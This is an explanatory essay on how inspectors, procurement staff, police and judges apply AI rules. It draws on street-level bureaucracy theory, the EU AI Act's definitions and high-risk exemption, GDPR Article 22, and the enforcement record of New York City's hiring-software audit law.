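# How Frontline Officials Interpret and Apply AI Rules

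## Frontline discretion and the AI rules that depend on it

Governments at every level make rules for artificial intelligence, from European Union legislation to the operating policy of a single police force. The people who write these rules rarely apply them. Instead, inspectors, data-protection staff, procurement officers, police officers and judges, many of them without technical training, must decide how general wording applies to a particular person, firm, purchase or case. Researchers in public administration have studied such officials since the late 1960s, mostly in welfare offices, schools, police departments and courts, and much of what they learned also applies to AI.

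New York City has enforced a law on hiring software since July 2023. It bars employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year for differences in how it scores or selects people by sex and race. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement. If a firm's software scores each application and a recruiter then reads the applications and picks people to interview, an official at the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has to decide whether the score substantially assisted the recruiter. If it did, a firm without an audit has broken the law, but if the recruiter barely glanced at the score, the firm may not have. The department's rules narrow the phrase, but the official still has to find out how much the recruiter relied on the score, and has to rely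 mainly on the firm for that evidence.

Scholars use "discretion" to mean an official's freedom to choose among actions. Sometimes a rule grants this freedom, but often it exists because nobody is watching closely.

### How a routine becomes the policy

The standard account of how officials use their discretion is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980). Lipsky studied public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work, including police officers, teachers, social workers, judges and health workers. He argued that they make policy, although officially they only carry it out.

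The argument starts from the working conditions of street-level workers, who never have enough time. Lipsky cites an observer of one American court who saw 72 percent of cases disposed of in a minute or less. Hiring more staff does not end the shortage, because demand rises to meet supply, much as new lanes on the Long Island Expressway filled with drivers until the traffic jam returned. The workers' goals are vague or conflict with each other. Judges, for example, must hurry cases along and also be fair to each defendant. Success is hard to measure. Most clients cannot go elsewhere, so their dissatisfaction does the agency little harm.

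Supervision is too weak to make up for this. Managers want results, while workers want to get through the day's cases safely and on their own terms, and managers can back only a few of their orders with serious penalties. A longer rulebook does not necessarily help either. American welfare regulations were so bulky, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the basic ones. Federal civil-rights compliance officers had too many duties for their resources, so they ended up setting their own priorities. An authority that adds AI law to its older duties without much new staff is in a similar position.

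A conscientious worker in these conditions cannot give each case the attention that the rule assumes. Workers therefore develop routines, such as standard questions, rough categories, and shortcuts for telling a serious case from a hopeless one. Citizens deal with these routines and never with the statute itself. This is what Lipsky means when he says that these workers make policy in their "crowded offices and daily encounters".

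Lipsky built this theory from his own observation and other people's field studies in American cities, and he presented it as an account of tendencies, with exceptions. He also thought these tendencies depended on working conditions, so that a legal-aid office that limited its lawyers to four or five cases at a time would behave differently from an overloaded one. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, which draws on a qualitative study, argues that Lipsky left out the discretion of senior managers, who can add to the confusion and shortage that frontline staff must cope with. The criticism seems right, and it matters for AI rules. The head of an authority who assigns two people to AI complaints has already decided much about how those complaints will be handled.

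### Discretion granted and discretion taken

Hupe (2013) points out in *Dimensions of Discretion* that discretion has several meanings. The most useful distinction is between the freedom a rule formally gives officials and what they do in practice. A sentencing law that sets a range of penalties formally gives judges discretion, but officials also exercise discretion where a rule was meant to leave none.

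Lipsky gives the example of the Boston Housing Authority, which adopted a rule in December 1968, under pressure from the federal government, to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff could offer an applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and an applicant who turned them down went to the bottom of the list. On paper this removed the staff's power to steer people, but many employees disliked sending applicants to projects where they did not want to live. They worried most about the elderly, poor white tenants whom the authority had traditionally favoured. They read the exceptions generously, telling favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and processing everyone else in the ordinary way. Files went missing, project managers failed to report vacancies to the central office, and the integration plan did not work.

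Officials who take discretion are not always abusing it. When New York State imposed mandatory life sentences for selling drugs, the law applied to addicts on methadone who had sold a single dose. A district attorney began charging such people with lesser offences whose penalties he thought fitted what they had done. But the same freedom allows another official to treat a similar case differently. In both cities, anyone who had read only the rule would have been wrong about what happened to people under it.

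### Rationing, easy cases and habits

Lipsky thought that overloaded workers cope in a few recurring ways, and they are worth knowing because they turn up in AI enforcement too.

Frontline officials ration services. A public agency can seldom charge for its services, so it makes them harder to get through queues, forms, awkward opening hours or a lack of information. An agency that accepts complaints only in writing discourages frivolous ones, but also some from people who have good grounds and little time. Officials can even use a rule meant to protect the public to ration services. Boston's housing inspectors had to make more than one attempt to reach a complainant. Some learned to telephone when nobody was likely to be home, and after three failed visits they could drop the case.

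An agency's caseload is therefore poor evidence of how much need exists. When researchers asked a sample of Detroit residents whether they needed a lawyer for a domestic matter, barely 1 percent said yes. Yet about 40 percent of the clients of legal aid and neighbourhood law offices had first come for help with domestic problems. People ask for help when they believe it is available. Similarly, a regulator may receive few complaints about AI because the industry is complying with the rules, because people do not know they can complain, or because they do not know that software was used on them.

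Workers also take the easy cases, a habit known as creaming. According to a passage of Lipsky's that the Manhattan Institute quotes, workers with too many clients tend to favour those most likely to succeed by the agency's own measures. Officials often cannot tell in advance who will succeed, and *Cream-skimming at the frontline (2022)* argues that they go by how well a client seems able to obtain and process information. Inspectors of AI systems face a similar temptation. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a required notice on its website, but trying to show that its model disadvantages older applicants takes data, expertise and months of work, and may fail.

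Finally, workers privately narrow their idea of the job until it is one they can do. A police officer may come to see the work as keeping order, with law enforcement secondary. A public defender picks a few cases to fight at trial and settles the rest. Lipsky observed that people hold rigidly to these private definitions because giving them up would bring back the strain they relieve. This helps explain why officials can resent a reform that looks trivial to their superiors. These definitions also make official and unofficial policy hard to tell apart. For example, one legal-aid office may have a written policy of accepting only emergencies, while another accepts everybody but its lawyers quietly concentrate on the neediest, and clients of the two offices get much the same treatment.

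### Which officials fit the theory

Police officers and judges easily fit the definition of street-level bureaucrats. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) used both, along with teachers, to develop the idea. An officer who decides whether to stop a person flagged by a facial-recognition camera is doing ordinary street-level work with a new source of suspicion. A judge has more formal authority than an officer and must usually give reasons, but also has a heavy caseload.

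Product inspectors fit the definition a little loosely. They meet the people they regulate and have discretion, but they impose obligations rather than provide services as a welfare office does, and the companies they regulate may have better lawyers than the state. An inspector of AI products may also spend most of the time with technical documents and never meet anyone the product has scored. Data-protection staff are in between, because they hear from individual complainants, often only in writing, and then deal with organisations. In Lipsky's book, they probably most resemble the overstretched civil-rights compliance officers.

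Procurement officers are the hardest group to fit into Lipsky's theory of frontline work. They deal with vendors, who come voluntarily and hope to be paid, rather than with the citizens whom the purchased system will sort. Still, a procurement officer who accepts a vendor's assurance about accuracy, or drops a demand for test results to meet a deadline, may affect more people than a caseworker does in a career. Lipsky's explanation rests on scarce time, unclear goals and results that are hard to measure, and a purchasing office can have all three. But its officers do not meet the affected citizens face to face, so the parts of the theory about controlling clients and managing their reactions do not apply.

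### From the street to the screen

Computers can take decisions away from officials altogether. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened in two large Dutch agencies.

One agency paid student grants. At first, officials knew many of the students and judged each case on its circumstances. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because they reasoned that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis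 call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff still handle cases, but through a program that fixes what they may enter and largely determines the result. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in students' forms and the computer decided. By the time of the article, students were increasingly entering their own data, and the agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which software settles routine cases and a person looks at one only if somebody objects.

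Dutch officials also lost discretion over speeding fines. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a driver could give only a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Then the government moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras came to record most violations. A central agency sent out fixed fines without a human deciding each case, and a missing sign no longer reduced them.

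On this account, discretion in both agencies moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into code, since they had to choose definitions, settle vague terms and decide which databases to link. Their choices could be legally wrong. For example, the designers of the student-grant system built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the system repeats the error in every case where it applies that rule, whereas a caseworker's misreading affects only some cases.

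Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and left open whether it would come to apply to policing, teaching or nursing. If/then rules translate easily into code, unlike rules that tell an official to weigh competing interests. Most rules on AI require such weighing, which suggests that the people who enforce them will keep their discretion for some time, even while others lose theirs to the systems being inspected.

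*Automation and discretion* (De Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) provides a partial test through a survey of inspectors at the Netherlands Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority. The survey took place in the autumn of 2018, when the agency was introducing a program called INSPECT. Inspectors entered what they had seen on a visit, and the program generated a verdict on whether the business had complied. They needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. Of 1,153 inspectors, 549 completed the questionnaire, and 82 of those used INSPECT. The program was decision-support software and not AI in the current sense.

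The researchers expected INSPECT users to feel that they had less discretion, and therefore to follow the rules more closely and pay less attention to circumstances and other people's views. Users did report a more rule-bound style (p = 0.044). They also reported feeling less free, but this result missed the usual 5 percent threshold (p = 0.069). They took the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors, into account slightly more rather than less (p = 0.065), and they were no less inclined to explain the rules or weigh mitigating circumstances. The feeling of lost freedom did not explain the more rule-bound style. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that the software may influence people directly, simply by putting rules in front of them.

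This evidence is weak either way. The effects are small, the inspectors described their own behaviour, and those who received the program early may have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not capture. The survey measured felt discretion with a single question, which asked about the authority's intervention policy, not INSPECT. In their abstract, the researchers report no evidence that automation curtails discretion, but in the discussion they say INSPECT users did experience less of it, which fits their results better. The survey also covers only the screen level, since inspectors still supplied the observations. The researchers could not follow the inspectors for longer because in April 2019 the responsible minister announced an end to the program's development, citing high costs and poor project management.

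Under INSPECT's permission rule, the decision to depart from a verdict moved up one level, to the supervisor. A question about felt freedom would miss this shift. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue more generally that AI redistributes discretion among frontline staff, managers and others, rather than simply restricting or enlarging it. In two Swedish municipalities, software suggested decisions on routine benefit applications, and caseworkers kept the applications that needed judgement. In Brazil, environmental police officers moved from patrols to work guided by data and GPS, which let commanders watch their decisions on a dashboard.

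Some of their examples show officials keeping old habits after new tools arrive. Swiss employment caseworkers who received computer-generated employability scores drifted towards the easier clients, a practice known as creaming. Judges in Pennsylvania often disregarded scores that predicted reoffending because they did not understand how the tool worked. Whoever introduced those scores presumably expected judges to use them. Like Boston's housing staff, the judges exercised discretion that the designers had not planned for.

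Goldsmith and Yang's paper is conceptual, and they chose its cases as illustrations, so it cannot show how often discretion moves in one direction or another. Their suggestion that AI could increase discretion and accountability together is more hopeful than their evidence warrants, since they support it with a diagram of their own and no measurements. Their narrower claim, that discretion tends to move when software is introduced, is better supported and agrees with the Dutch cases of 2002. Investigators can apply it to any automated system by asking who can now change the outcome.

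### Three kinds of rule

The rules that frontline officials apply to AI fall roughly into three groups.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the handling of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Though not written specifically for AI, it covers any AI system that processes information about identifiable people. Independent data-protection authorities enforce it and can impose fines. Article 22 restricts "solely" automated decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly significant effects in which no human has meaningfully taken part. An organisation may make them only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, and must then usually let that person obtain human intervention and contest the result. The United Kingdom kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU, and Parliament relaxed this restriction in 2025. The word "solely"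 is difficult for officials to apply. A bank employee who approves four hundred computer-generated refusals in a morning has taken part in some sense, but experiments on how readily people override an algorithm give reason to doubt that the employee checks very much.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 and applying in stages, treats AI more like a product. It bans a short list of practices and places its strictest remaining duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses it. These duties include keeping technical documentation and logs and arranging human oversight, so that a person can understand, question and override the output. National market surveillance authorities check compliance and can order a correction or withdrawal or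 impose a fine. Here too, someone other than the official often makes the first decision. For example, a provider may conclude that its hiring tool performs only a "narrow procedural task" and is therefore exempt from the high-risk duties, and an inspector can dispute this only after finding the tool.

Local and agency rules deal with particular tools or uses. Examples include New York's hiring law, police policies on who may run a facial-recognition search, contract terms that a purchasing office requires of AI vendors, and orders that agencies publish an inventory of the AI systems they use. Such rules are usually more specific than the European ones. They also tend to get less outside scrutiny, because the body that writes the rule may also use the tool and check its own compliance. The Dutch food authority's requirement of a supervisor's permission was a rule of this kind. It was clearly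 worded, but an inspector's freedom under it would have depended on how readily the supervisor gave permission.

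## How officials turn open legal terms into working tests

Officials applying a statutory phrase such as "substantially assist" usually also rely on guidance, technical standards or office forms in which other people have already narrowed its meaning. Much of this material has no legal force, but it often determines how a case is decided.

### From the statute to the decision

Legislators leave some terms in a statute open on purpose, so that a law on fast-changing technology does not go out of date.

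Guidance usually comes next. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes guidelines on what the Act's terms mean. These don't bind firms or authorities, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. But an inspector with a full caseload and little technical training will probably follow them anyway. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, tells businesses that market surveillance authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a firm that departs from it needs "a reasoned file". The New York department that enforces the hiring law issued a formal rule, which, unlike the Commission's guidelines, is binding on employers, and then explained it in non-binding slides.

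Technical standards for the AI Act come from CEN and CENELEC, European standards bodies in which companies take part. Standards are voluntary, but if a provider follows a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal), the Act presumes that the system meets the matching requirements. An official who disagrees has to rebut that presumption. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. The delay helped persuade legislators to pass the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the Act's duties for high-risk hiring tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

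Each office then turns the law and guidance into checklists, forms and templates. Internal checklists bind only the office's staff, but some forms bind outside organisations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete before they use a high-risk system. Once the Commission finalises the template, those deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The template's questions will largely determine what officials learn about a system, so officials may never hear about a harm that no question covers.

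The official's decision at the end of this chain binds the firm concerned unless a court overturns it. It does not formally bind other officials, but they may copy it, which is how Lipsky thought routines become policy. A court can correct a mistaken reading at any stage, but only after somebody brings a case.

### What counts as an AI system

The AI Act does not apply to software outside its definition of an "AI system". Under Article 3, an AI system must be machine-based, operate with some autonomy, and have explicit or implicit objectives. It must infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can affect its physical or virtual surroundings. It may also adapt after deployment.

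In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission divides this definition into seven elements, but most of them do little to distinguish AI from other software. Every program runs on a machine. A system is autonomous enough if it can produce an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if a person typed in the data. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends mostly on the inference element.

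Inference covers machine learning, in which software derives a model from data, and older expert systems, in which software reasons from knowledge that people have encoded. It excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, but people wrote the rules of the expert systems too. The Commission counts an early medical diagnosis program as AI and a database query that finds last month's customers as basic data processing. Yet it also lists sorting and matching among the operations through which a knowledge-based AI system can reason. Someone without technical training would struggle to apply this distinction to an unfamiliar product.

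The definition also excludes some software that learns from data. The Commission excludes models that merely speed up an established calculation, such as a weather simulation, and predictions no better than a simple average. It also excludes established optimisation methods, among which it includes "linear or logistic regression methods". Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and lenders have long used it to score borrowers. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so a broad reading of this exclusion would exempt many of the systems the list seems designed to cover. A narrow reading, limited to software that makes calculations faster, fits the Commission's examples better, but a provider that benefits from the broad reading has an incentive to argue for it.

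The Commission warns against applying the definition of an AI system mechanically and accepts that no exhaustive list of covered systems is possible. The law firm Reed Smith complained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* that the guidelines lack practical "grip". The complaint is fair, although law firms earn money by advising clients on unclear rules.

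Officials will need a quicker test than the seven-element definition. An obvious shortcut is to ask whether the developer trained the software on data. This would give the right answer for most modern hiring tools, but it would wrongly exclude expert systems and include some of the optimisation software that the Commission leaves out.

### The exemption that providers grant themselves

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include recruiting and selecting workers. Article 6(3) then lets a provider exempt a system on the list if it does at least one of the following:

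- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
- prepares the ground for an assessment that comes later.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

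The provider makes this judgement itself, before the system reaches the market. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the provider must record which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone, and must register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can ask for the record and evaluate the system. The authority can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules, so an official imposing this fine has to distinguish evasion from an honest mistake.

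The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Under the draft, the exemption is narrow, and most of the examples depend on whether the software organises information or evaluates it. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a narrow procedural task, but labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" is not. In hiring, a provider may exempt a program that checks an applicant's bar membership against an official register, or one that schedules interviews. It may also exempt a program that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen, but not one that chooses the qualifications itself.

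Providers have few ways to avoid this reading. Adding a human reviewer does not take a hiring tool off the high-risk list. Splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules does not help, because the European Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. A provider also cannot rule out hiring in its terms of service while promoting that use in its sales material. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because a recruiter can paste CVs into one that was not sold for hiring. The European Commission would treat such a product as high-risk if the provider's documents present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. If the documents do exclude those uses, an employer that turns the chatbot into a hiring tool may take on the provider's duties.

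The draft gives officials much more guidance than the text of Article 6(3), but it also introduces new open terms. The Commission explains "narrow" and "preparatory" partly by asking whether a system "materially" influences a decision, and in the hiring chapter it asks whether the influence is "appreciable" or "meaningful". None of these words is much more precise than the ones it explains. The drafters also seem to have trouble distinguishing the conditions. They exempt software that files CVs in a searchable database because it performs a narrow procedural task, but they cite the provision on preparatory tasks.

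### New York's three tests

New York chose tests that look more like arithmetic. In New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides, the department gives three alternative ways for a tool to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement:

- The employer relies on the tool alone, for example when résumé software decides who gets an interview.
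- The employer gives the tool more weight than any other criterion, for example when software and people both score applicants and the software's score counts for more.
- The employer uses the tool to overrule a conclusion that people have reached. In the department's example, recruiters choose ten applicants to interview and the software then removes those it rates a poor fit.

An official needs to establish only one of these. The tests are much easier to apply than the statutory phrase, at least when an employer combines scores by a formula, but they are also narrower. Most people would agree that a score making up 45 percent of a decision substantially assists it, yet the weighting test does not cover the tool if an interview makes up the other 55 percent.

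Many recruiters use no formula. They read an application with the score beside it and form an impression, so the official has no weights to compare and again depends on the employer's evidence. New York City advises employers to record which electronic tools they used, how they used them and what other methods they applied.

### One CV score under three laws

Suppose an employer uses software that a vendor trained on past hiring data. The software reads each applicant's CV and predicts, on a scale of 0 to 100, how well that person would do the job. The score counts for 30 percent of the final decision, an interview for 40 percent and references for 30 percent. The employer later raises the score's weight to 40 percent and lowers the interview's to 30 percent.

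| How the employer uses the score | New York hiring law | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 30%, interview 40%, references 30% | Not covered | High-risk | Probably not restricted |
| Score 40%, interview 30%, references 30% | Covered | High-risk | Less certain |
| Score alone decides who is interviewed | Covered | High-risk | Probably restricted |

In New York the swap changes the result because the score now outweighs every other criterion. The employer needs the audit and must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. If the score and the interview each counted for 35 percent, the tool would not meet the weighting test because the score would not outweigh the interview.

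Swapping the weights may make no difference to who gets the job. Suppose two applicants have equally good references, worth 80 points each. The software gives them 90 and 50, and the interviewer gives them 70 and 75. Their totals are 79 and 69 under the original weights, and 81 and 66.5 after the swap. The first applicant wins both times, although the interviewer prefers the second, because the software's scores are 40 points apart and the interviewer's only five. The software had the greatest influence here even when its official weight was 30 percent. The department did not explain in its slides whether "weight" means a share in the formula or an effect on the outcome, and an official who has only the formula will presumably take it to mean the share.

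The weights also apply only to people who reach the final round. If 500 people apply and the employer interviews 20, it has already eliminated 480. If it did so by score alone, it relied solely on the tool for that decision, and New York's law covers the decision regardless of the weights used later.

The software is high-risk under the AI Act regardless of the percentages. It is on the high-risk list because the vendor intends it for evaluating job applicants, and the exemption does not apply because predicting someone's performance from personal data is profiling. The European Commission's draft classifies a very similar tool as high-risk, one that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who can override it, partly because the rankings are a "primary input" to the decision. An employer could dispute that description of a score worth 30 percent, but the profiling would still rule out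 the exemption.

The position under the GDPR is less clear. The final decision does not look "solely" automated, because an interviewer and several referees contribute most of the total. However, the Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A data-protection official would have to decide, without a fixed threshold, whether an employer draws strongly on a score worth 30 or 40 percent. The case for applying Article 22 is much stronger for the 480 people the software eliminated, unless somebody meaningfully reviewed their applications.

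### When firms interpret the law first

In all three regimes, a firm usually decides how the law applies to its software before any official looks at it. The American sociologist of law Lauren Edelman studied what can happen after firms interpret the law themselves. Much of her research concerned the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employment discrimination but told employers little about how to comply.

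Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap by recommending written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. They promoted the complaint procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts had given them much reason to. As these arrangements spread, judges began to accept them as signs of compliance. In 1998 the US Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing, among other things, that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. A complaint procedure became an important part of that defence.

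Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations subject to a law help create the meaning that officials later apply to them. She and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures, often without checking whether the procedures worked. Some may have worked well, but Edelman objected that judges inferred fair treatment from their mere existence. Her evidence concerns judges, who hear arguments from both sides. An inspector who sees only the firm's file might be even more likely to accept the firm's reading of the law.

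The AI Act shows the early stage of this process. For *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners in Germany in July and August 2024, around the time the Act entered into force. The interviewees had trouble interpreting the Act's requirements and fitting them into their development work, and their organisations were already improvising solutions. One interviewee, from an industry association, said that terms such as "human-centric" are "simply not standardized or defined".

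Two earlier studies that Lawo and colleagues review had similar findings. Koh and colleagues found that companies wanted more precise definitions and easier access to legal advisers, the kind of intermediary that Edelman considered highly influential. Liebl and Klein found that most practitioners considered record-keeping, human oversight and technical documentation manageable, although fewer than a quarter of respondents found most of the requirements straightforward. Firms can show that they have met these duties by producing documents and naming a responsible person, much as employers once produced complaint procedures. The similarity raises the possibility that the documents lack substance, but it is not evidence that they do.

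None of this research shows officials adopting the firms' reading. Lawo and colleagues did not interview officials, and their seven volunteers, all men living in Germany, cannot represent European industry. The duties for high-risk hiring systems do not yet apply, so there are no enforcement decisions to compare with the firms' assumptions.

The regulatory structure gives reason to expect Edelman's pattern. Providers classify their own systems, companies help write the standards, and the European Commission plans to keep collecting practical examples from providers and deployers as it revises its guidelines.

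For now, though, the Commission seems to have more influence than firms over how the exemption is read. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warned businesses that the exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipate, which is not the reading industry would have chosen. Businesses had until 23 July 2026 to ask for changes, so comparing the draft with the final guidelines will give an early indication of how far they succeeded. The stronger test will come after December 2027, when authorities can check whether the exemption files match the software. If authorities accept a file because it follows the usual industry template, they will be deferring to industry practice, as Edelman's judges did.

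## Inspecting hiring software in New York City

New York's hiring law, Local Law 144 of 2021, has produced the fullest public record so far of consumer-protection staff enforcing an AI rule. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law alongside others on hidden fees, work schedules and delivery workers' pay. State auditors have examined how the department handled complaints and reviewed employers, and two groups of researchers have searched for the documents that employers are supposed to publish.

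### What employers must do

Besides the yearly independent bias audit, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires an employer or employment agency to publish on its website a summary of the audit results and the date it began using the tool. The advance notice to candidates must also name the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

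These duties are limited. An employer can post a general notice on its careers page, even if the notice does not mention the job in question. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. The company that built the tool has no duties under the law, although it may commission an audit for several of its customers to share.

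The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify a candidate. Employers can contest a fine before an administrative tribunal. In 2022 the department proposed charging $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that.

### How an impact ratio works

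The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group it selected, then divides that by the highest share for any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

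American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. The software in the example passes. But suppose another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the software advanced 10 of them. The auditor reports the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratio. If all 40 were women, the software advanced 52 of 140 women, and the ratio falls to 0.74.

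For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss differences among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The department's rules include an invented example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". A quarter of the Asian women score above the median, compared with three quarters of the Hispanic men, so the Asian women's ratio is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The employer might be breaking anti-discrimination law, but in the city the Commission on Human Rights handles such claims, not the department.

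### From a 311 call to the department

A job applicant who suspects a violation can complain through the department's website or by calling 311, the city's information and complaint line. The department asks for details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice the applicant received, and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who received no notice will probably not know the tool's name, or even that the employer used one.

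The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, tested this route in an audit that covered July 2023 to June 2025 and was published in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to 311 about hiring tools never reached the department. The law firm does not give the number of calls, so the exact percentage is less informative than the general pattern. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one auditor posing as a complainant was told to take the matter to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. City staff did not log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

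*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department received very few complaints in those two years and did not find out why. Lipsky's warning about caseloads applies here, because few complaints are poor evidence that employers are obeying the law if most callers end up at the wrong agency.

### Thirty-two employers, one problem or seventeen

Besides relying on complaints, the department's staff reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits. They found these companies through work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The staff identified one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results.

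These 17 are potential problems, and one company could account for several of them. The department has not agreed to investigate them all, so nobody has established how many were violations. Even so, the two reviews' findings differ so much that a stricter reading of the rules probably doesn't explain the gap on its own.

The comptroller's explanation was that staff had not followed the department's own procedures. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these investigations, but staff did not use it, according to DLA Piper. They also did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether an employer might have broken the law, although the department had arranged for the office's technical help. Cunningham and Witt write only that the department did not consistently seek help in deciding whether the law covered a tool. The department itself told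 the City Council, in testimony on a different AI bill, that it "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence".

Finding some of the missed problems probably did not require an expert. Anyone with a checklist can see whether a summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data and the number of people whose race or sex was unknown. It is harder to judge whether artificial test data resemble real applicants, or whether an auditor has an indirect financial interest in the vendor. Staff did not use the workbook, so the comptroller's audit cannot show how well ordinary inspectors would have done with it.

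The choice of companies matters more than the missed problems. All 32 had published an audit, so they had made some effort to comply, and the review could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

### What a missing audit means

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) covered employers in general, including those that had published nothing. About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

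Hiring software is common, so these numbers look very low. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation, because the outsider does not know whether the rule applies. They therefore do not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law.

An employer with no published audit may not need one, because it uses no hiring software or gives the software's score too little weight to meet the "substantially assist" test. Other employers are in violation because they have never heard of the law, are using a tool while they look for an auditor, or have decided to keep their audit private. The students may also have missed a few audits posted in obscure places. A missing notice is not necessarily a violation either, since an employer can send it by email.

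An employer has a good reason to keep a bad audit private, because publishing it could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. Employers may therefore publish mainly favorable audits. The students found 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96 percent of which were above 0.8. That could mean the tools treat groups similarly, or that employers with worse results published nothing.

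A longer search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had audits they could find, while more than 98 percent used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because some of that software only stores and sorts applications, and some of the companies may not hire in New York. The city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, so anyone who had not saved a copy lost access to the earlier results.

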